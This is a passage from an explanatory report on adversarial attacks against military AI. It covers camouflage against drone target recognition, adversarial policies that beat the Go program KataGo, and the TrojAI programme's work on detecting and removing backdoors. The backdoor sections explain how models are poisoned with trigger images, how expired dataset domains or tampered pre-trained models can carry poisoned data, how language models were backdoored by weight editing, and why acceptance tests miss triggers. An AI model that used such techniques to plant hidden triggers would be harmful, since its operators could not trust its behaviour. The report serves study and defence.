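Bold paint is therefore a poor way to break a tracker's lock. A regular stripe pattern might make the tracker slip by a stripe or two, but it would still be on the truck. Cover works better, because if the truck drives behind trees or under a roof, the tracker may copy the cover's appearance and follow that instead. Unusual paint could be more effective against a learned model, either by misleading the network that draws the target's outline or by preventing a detector from flagging the truck. If the pilot finds the target without the detector, only the effect on the outline matters.

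### Claimed hit rates

Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through a live video feed, typically succeed only 10–15% of the time. Highly skilled pilots usually reach 30–50%. CSIS puts the success rate at around 10–20% without autonomous navigation and 70–80% with it, and reports that units using it often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

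The study summarises this as a three- to fourfold improvement, but going from 10–20% to 70–80% is a 3.5- to eightfold increase. Compared with the skilled pilots, the gain is only about 1.4 to 2.7 times. The study relied on interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, and CSIS doesn't describe a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the guidance. Some of the improvement could come from using the guided drones on easier missions.

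Accounts also differ on whether AI drones can hit moving targets. CSIS reports that VGI-9 can strike vehicles travelling at up to 80 km/h, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* states that AI drones "can't hit moving trucks yet". Even after locking on, a drone steers towards the vehicle as a whole and may miss the weak spot a pilot would aim for.

These drones were still rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, out of nearly two million drones in total. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes the AI in current drones as limited additions on the way to fully AI-powered drones. An opponent trying to fool a learned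 model may therefore find that the drone doesn't use one for the decision they want to influence.

### Silhouettes, decoys and cages

At Engels-2, Russia also painted outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac beside the real aircraft. At a naval base, it painted the outline of at least one submarine, with a mock-up of its conning tower. Unlike the tyres, which make a real target harder to recognise, the silhouettes offer a false one. A person studying an image closely can notice that a painted bomber has no height or shadow, but a detector that relies mostly on outlines may still mark it as an aircraft. An infrared seeker, however, may not detect the same contrast between paint and tarmac as a colour camera.

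Crews repainted some Black Sea Fleet warships at about the time Ukraine began using Storm Shadow. According to the War Zone article on protecting bombers, they blacked out large areas with infrared-suppressing paint. This was better suited than ordinary paint to countering an infrared seeker, but the outlet again inferred the purpose, which it took to be breaking up the silhouette the missile uses to find its target.

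Inflatable tanks and dummy guns are meant to fool both people and detectors. CSIS lists them among the most pressing problems for target-recognition software, but also says the software can recognise decoys that deceive the human eye. Both can be true because a detector trained only on real tanks has not been trained to reject a good copy, but engineers who collect pictures of the copies can train it to pick up small differences. Other sensors also help. Skydio's X10D, an American reconnaissance drone used in Ukraine, measures temperatures, which can help an operator tell whether a vehicle was running recently.

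General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, also argued in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 is not enough, because modern algorithms would discount it immediately. In remarks quoted by The War Zone, he said a convincing decoy also has to imitate the real aircraft's signature and the routine activity around it.

Nets, cages and metal shells on vehicles are mainly meant to stop a drone or set it off early. Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), a Lithuanian article based on reporting by The Telegraph, describes tanks under hangar-shaped shells of corrugated metal and others with flexible rods that branch out like a dandelion. A soldier watching the drone's video can easily recognise a moving metal shed as an armoured vehicle, but a detector trained only on bare tanks may miss it because the shell covers the turret and changes the outline. The Ukrainian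 Avengers team already tests its models on pictures that include anti-drone nets. Nets along a road can also stop a drone whose software has recognised its target correctly.

### The June 2025 raid and the museum bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched drones at Russian bombers from trucks it had smuggled into Russia, in an operation it called Spiderweb. The SBU claims to have destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by the defence intelligence company Janes, found damage at four airbases. An attack on a fifth, Ukrainka, failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

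In hromadske's *Ukraine's SBU releases drone footage of Spiderweb strikes on Russian strategic aircraft*, the SBU says the drones combined autonomous algorithms with manual control. A drone that lost its signal could continue along a planned route and detonate on contact with the target. Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb* considers it highly likely that nobody on site flew the drones by hand. Operators elsewhere could still have steered them over a data link.

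Several outlets reported that Ukraine had prepared the software with pictures of old Soviet bombers. Litnarovych's *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases. Here’s How* names the Tu-95MS, Tu-160 and Tu-22M3 at a museum in Poltava and attributes the claim to the online outlet Clash Report. Euromaidan Press' *At least 150 AI-guided Ukrainian drones strike 41 Russian aircraft* quotes a version in which military intelligence scanned bombers "last year", which would be 2024, and trained AI to recognise them and dive. GIPI's *Ukraine Trained AI for Its ‘Spiders Web’ Airfield Drone Attacks* traces the story to the Ukrainian news site Antikor, dates the photography to 2023, and reports that intelligence officers took hundreds of pictures from every angle.

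The story is plausible, since a museum aircraft offers close views that satellite images can't provide. But the accounts differ on the date and credit an agency other than the one that ran the raid, and the SBU's statement about algorithms does not mention the museum. Planners could also have used such photographs to choose where a human operator should aim. The raid also doesn't show whether the tyres work, because operators who saw the aircraft on video would have recognised them with or without tyres.

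### Striped trucks in 2026

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with bold black-and-white paint began to circulate on Telegram. In *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) distinguishes at least two patterns, broadly straight stripes and leaf-like swirls, both of which extend over the wheels and tyres. Commentators compared them to the dazzle paint on British ships in the First World War, which made it hard for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's speed and course but did not hide the ship.

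At the time, Ukraine was attacking supply trucks far behind the front. The monitoring group Tochnyi counted 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, according to Lrytas. One of the main weapons was the Hornet, an American-made drone whose developers trained it on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. According to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, the Hornet reportedly costs $6,000, and its operator chooses an object, possibly one the AI has flagged, which the drone then attacks. One person could supervise several drones this way.

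Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that patterns missing from the training data would certainly affect a detector. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution", meaning the truck no longer resembles the pictures the model learned from. Developers have a reason not to make a model too tolerant of such differences. De Cubber said that a model trained on military buses shouldn't also mark school buses.

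The stripes don't confuse a person, and probably help them spot the truck sooner. Newdick therefore thinks the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to look, presumably while a drone searches by itself. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike, though this doesn't help with trucks the software misses.

The paint may make no difference to a thermal camera, which detects heat from the engine and bodywork. In *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana, the researcher Branka Marijan expects the paint to give very little protection if the drone relies mainly on heat. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, adds that the paint's effect also depends on how the drone combines its cameras and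 whether it reduces the truck's heat signature.

Russian military bloggers were sceptical too. Lidovky.cz's *Rusové nasadili na frontě „zebrovozy“. Věří, že kamufláž je ochrání před drony* quotes one channel that joked the trucks would be safe only in a herd of zebras, and another that doubted stripes could confuse a correlation tracker, let alone a modern drone with AI.

### How fast the models catch up

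Moore said in 2024 that if an American model is updated only twice a year, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the day after an update. At the same event, Gregory Allen of CSIS cited Bondar's view that models in Ukraine have to change every week because Russian tactics do. Central Command's answer was to let soldiers label new pictures and retrain models without an engineer. It selected five vendors from about 100 applicants, and five groups of users were to try the vendors' models the following month.

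If engineers need R days to retrain a detector and the enemy changes the pattern every T days, the detector is out of date for R/T of the time. If retraining takes a week and the pattern changes every 30 days, that is about 23% of the time. If R is longer than T, the detector is always out of date.

The clearest published figure for how quickly Ukraine updates its recognition systems comes from Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises aircraft and missiles. Its team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon, and then updates all the stations remotely. CSIS reports that vision models are retrained frequently but gives no typical interval. Companies train them on footage from their own battlefield operations, pictures from social media and selected parts of the defence ministry's data. The maker of ZIR, a targeting module, trained its software on openly available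 data.

Engineers cannot label striped trucks until the trucks appear in footage, and Humphreys estimates that retraining would take thousands of images. Newdick notes that developers can train models rapidly in a digital environment, so they may be able to shorten the wait by adding many stripe patterns to existing pictures of trucks. He is unsure whether this would work against an endless supply of new patterns.

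Retraining could even make the painted vehicles easier to find, since a drone could search for the stripes and few other vehicles have them. Marijan warns that a model trained too heavily on one pattern might also flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. Russia could exploit the same error by putting stripes on cheap decoys.

Ukraine's interceptor drones may face a similar problem. According to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a translation of an article in The Economist, some Russian drones now carry dazzle patterns too, presumably to make them harder to identify. Brave1 acknowledged the Russians were adapting but claimed Ukraine was adapting faster. It gave RFE/RL no details, and there are no public figures to check the claim against.

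Both sides can also guide drones through fibre-optic cables, which give the pilot a clear picture all the way to the target, so neither jamming nor the paint helps the defender much. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, points out in the France 24 report that jamming first encouraged greater autonomy and then also led Ukraine to guide some drones this way.

### Optimised patterns or unfamiliar appearances

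Infobae compares the stripes with two laboratory attacks, one in which a patterned plastic turtle was mistaken for a rifle and one in which stickers on a road steered a Tesla towards the wrong lane. Humphreys sees the same principle at work, because unexpected features cover the expected ones. The comparison is fair for the result, but an optimised adversarial pattern is calculated against a particular model or a substitute for it, and there is no public evidence that Russia did this for the tyres, the stripes or the silhouettes. The amateurish paintwork that Lidovky.cz describes also makes such a calculation unlikely.

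An unfamiliar pattern can still help hide a vehicle, even if it isn't optimised. In the simulated tests by Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, random blocks of colour also hid some vehicles, though fewer than half as many as optimised blocks did. The figures don't apply to the trucks in Ukraine, but they make it plausible that the stripes on them have a modest effect.

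Retraining the model on pictures of tyres or stripes should remove most of their effect, but an attacker could then compute a pattern optimised to fool the retrained model. Neither army has much reason to announce such an attack, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A pattern that was repeated accurately on several vehicles and hid them better than random paint in the same colours would be stronger evidence that someone had.

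## Superhuman Go programs beaten by weak but trained opponents

Printed patches and painted trucks interfere with how a learned model recognises objects. Some military systems also use a learned model, called a policy, to choose actions based on the current situation, such as which way to turn in a dogfight. An opponent can make a policy fail without disguising anything, just by choosing certain moves. The best evidence comes from the board game Go, where programs much stronger than any human have lost to an opponent that beginners can beat.

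### Training by self-play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, which the opponent can capture by occupying all the empty points next to it.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search then plays out sequences of moves in memory. When it is KataGo's turn in such a sequence, the search follows the move with the highest value of

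V + α × P × √(N − 1) / (1 + n).

V is the average of the network's estimates for the positions reached through that move, and P is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of times the search has visited the current position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and α is a constant. The second term directs the search to moves it has hardly tried, unless P is very small. Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, but a mistake can survive if the network gives the right move a low probability or also misjudges the positions that follow.

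KataGo learned by playing about 57 million games against itself, and training adjusted its network to predict which moves the search would prefer and which side would win. The same program played both sides, so positions it tends not to create rarely appeared, and training did little to correct the network's judgement of them. An idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training reaches very few of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions.

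An adversarial policy is one trained to make a particular opponent play badly. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) demonstrated the idea on simulated humanoids, whose policies failed when a trained opponent's movements gave them unusual observations. Those humanoids were below human level, so they might have failed only because they lacked skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

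### How the attacking program learned

The team started with a small, untrained network and had it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. They trained it only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During its search, the attacking program used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights, which puts the attack between white-box and black-box.

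The attacking program would have learned slowly if it had lost every game, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a later version once it won more than half its games. After it reached the newest version, the team increased KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits per move.

The first attempt produced a trivial trick. Without search, KataGo passed too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules for computer Go. This took only 0.13% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early and repeated the training, and the new attacker found a different weakness. It played about a million games and used 14% of KataGo's computing, a share that the same group later re-estimated at 10%. The attacker also beat KataGo without the ban on passing:

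| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman above 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helped in eight of ten lost positions from games against an earlier version of the attacker, where 500,000 visits were enough to find a winning move. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

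### The ring

The attacker begins by placing a few stones that seem lost. KataGo surrounds them with stones that join into a closed ring. Over many moves, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. Finally, the attacker fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

For most of the game, KataGo has simple ways to avoid losing, such as capturing the stones inside the ring. Wang and colleagues think even someone who has played for a few months might find them. Yet KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the ring is captured.

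The attacker plays poorly. The team let the public play against it on an online Go server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice level. Its plan gives away much of the board and works only if the opponent fails to save the ring. The test slightly favoured the humans because the attacker's search still used KataGo's network to predict their moves, though the researchers doubt this made much difference.

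Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert player, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo that others had set up. He also won when the program started with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, at 100,000 visits per move. The attacking program, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo. A person who understood the idea could adapt it to other programs much better than the attacker could. In a war, one side could likewise need heavy computing only to discover a trick, which it could then teach to its pilots.

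### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring trap was already under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games against the updated networks. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 network playing at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was to train KataGo against the latest attacker, then the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The other was to change the network's design. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, judges groups by a local rule that fails on large ones. The team therefore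 trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, final attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
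| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack was new. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing. The ring attacks differed in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to people, but each was enough to get past a defence that had dealt with earlier rings.

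The transformer's result shows that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. It is not evidence that such a program can be attacked with little computing, because the team had trained it only briefly and the attacker used more than four times as much computing.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. A defender who could find attacks with less computing might therefore be able to train against enough of them.

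### Work since the Go studies

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates don't describe current versions. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly looked for the same weakness in other games and for more efficient ways to find it.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar test with a fighting game, in which each policy was frozen while an exploiter trained against it until the exploiter stopped improving. One policy lost 96% of games on one side of the screen and 91% on the other. Policies trained against a varied population of opponents were harder to exploit than those trained only against the current version of themselves. Human players could still beat them fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

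Policies that cooperate can fail too. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a policy earned a reward of 240 when it played with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 with a partner trained to find its weaknesses. It had learned to rely on both agents moving clockwise around each other. The method kept the partner from simply sabotaging the game, so the low score reflects a real weakness in the policy. Drones trained only with copies of themselves might have similar trouble when a different model joins the swarm.

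*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for starting situations in which a policy fails, without training an opponent. Such methods could reduce the work an attacker has to do, but they would also help a defender test a policy before using it.

An attacker can also interfere directly with an agent's actions. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) removed some of the moves available to self-play agents in poker and other games. Carefully chosen removals did more damage than random ones, and in one family of poker games the ratio grew from 2.2 to 4.8 as the games became more complex. The agents did not recover with further training. KataGo's opponents could not remove its moves. Doing so is more like damaging an aircraft's controls than outmanoeuvring it. *ASGARD* (2026), a paper on protecting drone controllers, cites earlier work in which retraining only partly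 stopped attacks by a learned policy. It proposes correcting corrupted actions during flight instead.

### Learned policies in the air

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which began with simulated dogfights, put learned policies in control of a fighter. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an agent that switches between policies, each specialised for one part of a fight. The agent beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 and came second in the tournament.

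In December 2022, AI agents from DARPA's ACE program flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in flight tests. They fought simulated AI "red-team" opponents, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In 2023 the aircraft flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first such test in the air. Breaking Defense reported that officials declined to give the win/loss ratio, citing national security.

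Even a perfect record would not show how the policy would do against an opponent trained to exploit it. Suppose a policy loses 1% of ordinary fights but 97% of those that involve one rare manoeuvre, which comes up once in 10,000 fights. Its overall loss rate is

0.9999 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 0.97 ≈ 0.0101,

or 1.01%, so hardly any test would reveal the problem. An opponent who can force the manoeuvre every time raises the loss rate to 97%. The average depends on how often each situation occurs, and in a fight the enemy has some control over that.

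A "red team" opponent may not have been trained against the particular policy under test. Training one against that policy gives a better estimate of how badly it can lose, but the estimate is only a lower bound, because a stronger exploiter may exist. Mathematical proof could in principle rule out larger losses, but the Pentagon's programme update, quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), described the ACE team's tests as coming "in advance of formal verification methods" for AI-based autonomy.

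Drone swarms raise the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) trains a policy to decide which incoming drones to intercept first. It also cites formation-flight and pursuit policies that were trained in simulation and then worked on real quadcopters without retraining. An enemy with a copy of the interception policy could look for arrangements of cheap drones that draw fire away from the dangerous ones.

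### How far the comparison holds

The attack on KataGo took about a million games. If a dogfight lasts five minutes, a million of them would take about nine and a half years of continuous flying. The ACE team made 21 test flights in less than a year. An enemy could not get that much practice against real aircraft, but with a copy of the policy and 1,000 simulators running at normal speed, it could do so in about three and a half days. Protecting the policy is therefore much more important than hiding individual flights. The attackers also trained against earlier versions of KataGo, all of which are public, while an air force would keep earlier versions of its policy secret.

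An enemy without a copy of the target system could train against a substitute and hope the attack transfers. The Go attacker did poorly against programs it hadn't trained on, although Pelrine's wins show that human insight can partly make up for poor transfer.

The attack is also harder to carry out in the air, where wind, sensor noise and small differences between aircraft would disturb a rehearsed manoeuvre, than in Go, where a stone lands exactly where the player puts it. In the 2022 flights, the ACE team found differences between the aircraft's behaviour and the simulation, according to DARPA (2023). An exploit that depends on precise timing might fail because of such differences. The ring trap also requires the attacker to fall far behind for most of the game. This does not matter in Go if the trap works, but a pilot who gives up a good position that way may be shot down before the trap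 closes.

In other respects, Go is easier to defend than air combat. Tseng and colleagues chose it partly because an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves and because the programs are so much better than people. An enemy aircraft has far more possible actions, and nobody has shown that air-combat policies outperform human pilots by as much. No one appears to have published an attack of this kind on an air-combat agent, so it is not known how vulnerable these agents are.

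Human supervision could help a great deal. The X-62A carried a safety pilot who could take control, and in all the attacks Tseng and colleagues analysed, an amateur could have saved the game by taking over at the right moment. But the supervisor has to notice the danger in time, and KataGo's own estimates gave almost no warning. A safety pilot may have seconds to react, compared with the minutes a Go player can spend studying the board, and a person overseeing a swarm may not be watching the right drone.

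## TrojAI and the search for backdoors in finished models

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker puts into a model on purpose, unlike the one that lets people beat KataGo. The buyer of a finished target-recognition model can examine its weights and test it on pictures, but often can't see the training data and doesn't know what a trigger might look like. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme to find out whether software can detect backdoors under these conditions. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that scanning can reduce the risk, but that defenders can't be certain a model is clean even after they have tried to remove a backdoor.

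### How a backdoor gets in

In published research, attackers most often use poisoned training examples. Suppose engineers are training a model to tell tanks from civilian trucks. An attacker slips 100 pictures of tanks with a small yellow square on the hull into the 10,000 training pictures, all labelled "truck". The tanks in these pictures look like any other tanks, so the model can't get the 100 labels right by learning more about tanks. It can get them right by learning to react to the square. In a much simplified form, the trained model might compute

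tank score = E − 6q,

where E is the evidence from the hull, turret and tracks, and q is 1 if the square is visible and 0 if it isn't. The model reports a tank if the score is above zero. A tank with E = 3 scores 3 without the square and −3 with it. On pictures without the square, the second term vanishes and the model gives the same answers as an honest one. If an honest model gets 95% of ordinary test pictures right, so does this one. A real network doesn't separate the two terms so neatly and may lose a little accuracy.

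The attacker may not need many pictures. Reese and colleagues cite successful attacks that poisoned 1% of the training data, and some as little as 0.005%. Getting the pictures into the training set can also be easy. Some large public collections are spread over many servers whose domains sometimes expire. The security researcher Will Pearce pointed out in 2023 that anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the pictures there, while developers continue to download from it.

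An attacker can instead publish a tampered pre-trained model and wait for others to build on it. Early experiments with image classifiers showed that a backdoor can survive retraining for a new task. Ukrainian drone developers who retrain open-source models could inherit a backdoor this way. A supplier who trains the model could also insert a backdoor.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by directly altering a finished model's weights, which takes very little data. Researchers did this to language models with 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, often with a success rate near 100% and hardly any loss of ordinary performance. A backdoor can also be built into the network's structure, but TrojAI left this kind out because a buyer can compare the structure with the published design.

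### Why ordinary tests miss it

An acceptance test usually measures accuracy on a large set of labelled pictures. Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in one picture per million. The probability that a test on 100,000 pictures contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. A tester would need about three million pictures for a 95% chance of including it, and an attacker can choose a trigger that is much rarer than one in a million. Even if the trigger does turn up, it causes one error. A model with 95% accuracy makes about 5,000 errors on such a test anyway, and nobody has a reason to single out that one.

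Narrower triggers are even harder to hit by accident. TrojAI's test teams trained some models to react to a coloured shape only if it was on one class of object, in one position or in one colour. To teach a model this, they also put the shape on other objects during training and left those labels correct. A trigger could make an object detector miss an object, report one that wasn't there or put the box around an object in the wrong place. In one example, a detector found every zebra in a picture except the one with a patch on it.

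A trigger can be a formation of moving objects as well as a mark on one object. One of the test teams trained a simulated wheeled vehicle to drive to a target and avoid an obstacle, using a laser sensor to locate the things around it. If other moving objects flanked or tailed the vehicle in a set formation, it headed for the obstacle instead. Testing the model on single sensor readings would probably not reveal this, because the tester would have to think of the formation.

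### How TrojAI tested the scanners

The programme began in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022 to cover removing backdoors. The test teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models included image classifiers, object detectors, language models, small networks that recognise malware, and agents that navigate simulated mazes. The largest had nine billion weights.

Research teams received some of the models, were told which ones had backdoors, and used them to build scanners, programs that examine a model and estimate the probability that it has a backdoor. NIST, the US standards institute, then ran the scanners without internet access on models the teams had never seen. In later rounds the teams received fewer examples, in some cases only one clean model and one with a backdoor.

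False alarms were a major problem throughout. A badly trained model may consistently confuse two classes, and an adversarial patch can fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Scanners can flag either weakness as a backdoor. The test teams therefore tried to make their models as accurate as possible and reasonably resistant to adversarial inputs, but the false alarms continued.

The programme's main measure of success eventually became the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a scanner gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen model with a backdoor than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The share of backdoors a scanner finds also depends on how high a score has to be before the user rejects a model, so an AUC of 0.95 doesn't mean that the scanner finds 95% of them.

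### Inspecting the weights

One approach, weight analysis, doesn't require running the model. The scanner computes statistics for each layer, such as the average and the extreme weights, and a classifier trained on known examples labels them as suspicious or not.

Some backdoors leave a trace that is easy to explain. Suppose a trigger makes the model assign any object to one target class. In the last layer, each class has its own row of weights. The target class has to accept the features of all kinds of objects as long as the trigger is there, so its row collects unusually large positive weights. Say the row sums of nine classes lie between 1.0 and 1.6 and that of the tenth is 4.1. Dixon's Q test, a statistical test for a single outlier, divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the whole range:

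Q = (4.1 − 1.6) / (4.1 − 1.0) ≈ 0.81.

A value this close to 1 makes the tenth class suspicious. One team used this test, but it is suitable only for triggers that work on every class.

Comparing individual weights between models is harder, because two networks can do the same calculation with their internal units in a different order. One team sorted the weights in each layer by size before comparing them. For models trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs. For models fine-tuned from a pre-trained one, it lowered the AUC, in one case from 1.0 to 0.80. The units in these models are still in much the same order, so sorting throws away useful information.

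Weight analysis also works less well on large models, in which an attacker can spread a backdoor over many slight changes.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The other main approach, trigger inversion, searches for the trigger itself. The scanner takes clean pictures and uses the gradient to look for a small pattern that makes the model switch to a chosen class. RAND's team made its patches in essentially the same way. The scanner repeats the search for every class the attacker might have chosen. If nine classes need a pattern of about 400 pixels and the tenth needs only 30, the model probably has a shortcut to the tenth class.

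Finding a pattern that changes a model's answer doesn't prove that anyone planted it, since adversarial patches can change a clean model's answers too. TopoTrigger, a method from one of the TrojAI teams, is meant to distinguish planted triggers from these patches. It favours patterns in one piece, produces several candidates, and gives a classifier their shape, colour and effect on the model's answers. The classifier's accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of example models, so further improvement would require many more models.

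Trigger inversion takes far more computing than weight analysis, but it produces a candidate trigger that people can inspect and test, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. It can fail if the scanner is searching for the wrong kind of trigger. For example, TrojAI's test teams used colour filters over the whole picture as triggers, which a search for compact patches may miss. Reese and colleagues still consider trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for larger models.

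### Detection rates by task

The table gives the AUC for two weight-analysis methods and for the best other method in the same round, if Reese and colleagues report it.

| Task | Weight statistics | Direct comparison of weights | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
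| Answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Maze with a simple layout | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze with random obstacles | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Malware detection, three rounds | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 | – | – |

The two object-detection rounds are the most relevant to AI weapons. Comparing weights directly detected backdoors almost perfectly in 2022 but hardly better than guessing in 2023, although the task was the same. The 2023 models had more varied triggers, which may be why. Another method scored 0.93 on them, so the backdoors were detectable, but a buyer who had chosen a scanner based on the 2022 results could have chosen the wrong one. Computing the weight statistics for the 2023 round also took about 34 hours, compared with ten minutes for the first malware round.

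Scanners also carried over poorly from one field to another. A method's general idea might still apply, but the teams had to do a lot of work to make an image scanner useful for text. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models.

The programme also found what it calls natural trojans, shortcuts that a model learns from its training data without any attacker. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass, for example, may rely on the grass to identify cows. A positive scan is therefore weak evidence of sabotage, but it may still point to a fault worth fixing, because an opponent could exploit a natural trojan just like a planted one.

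The researchers also tried their scanners on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. The scanners performed unevenly, so this doesn't rule out such attacks.

### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away every suspicious model would be expensive, so the programme also tested ways of repairing them. It scored a repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀.

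Here A₀ and A₁ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs before and after. Suppose a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 10% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%. Its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A repair that leaves the trigger working 19% of the time but doesn't reduce accuracy also scores 0.81. An army might strongly prefer one of these repairs, so it would need to see both parts of the score.

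According to Reese and colleagues, the repairs reduced the threat but could leave some of the backdoor behind, and they always made the model somewhat less accurate. Repairing a model that has no backdoor therefore lowers its accuracy without any benefit.

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on a small problem. The researchers, from Norway's defence research establishment and two universities, trained a network with about 10,500 weights to tell attacks on a computer network from harmless traffic. The trigger was an unusual value of time-to-live, a counter that limits how far a data packet can travel. They added it to 1% of the records and labelled any attacks among them as harmless. The trained network recognised 91% of ordinary attacks but only 5% of attacks with the trigger.

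Overall accuracy would hardly have revealed the backdoor. It fell only from 99.3% to 97.8% when every test record contained the trigger, because most of the traffic was harmless and the network still classified it correctly. Even a test full of triggers can therefore look acceptable if nobody checks the results for attacks separately.

To find the backdoor, Høyheim and colleagues used the fact that this kind of network reduces to a plain weighted sum for any single record. Units with a negative input output zero and drop out of the calculation. The contribution of each feature to the answer is then

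contribution = coefficient × value of the feature,

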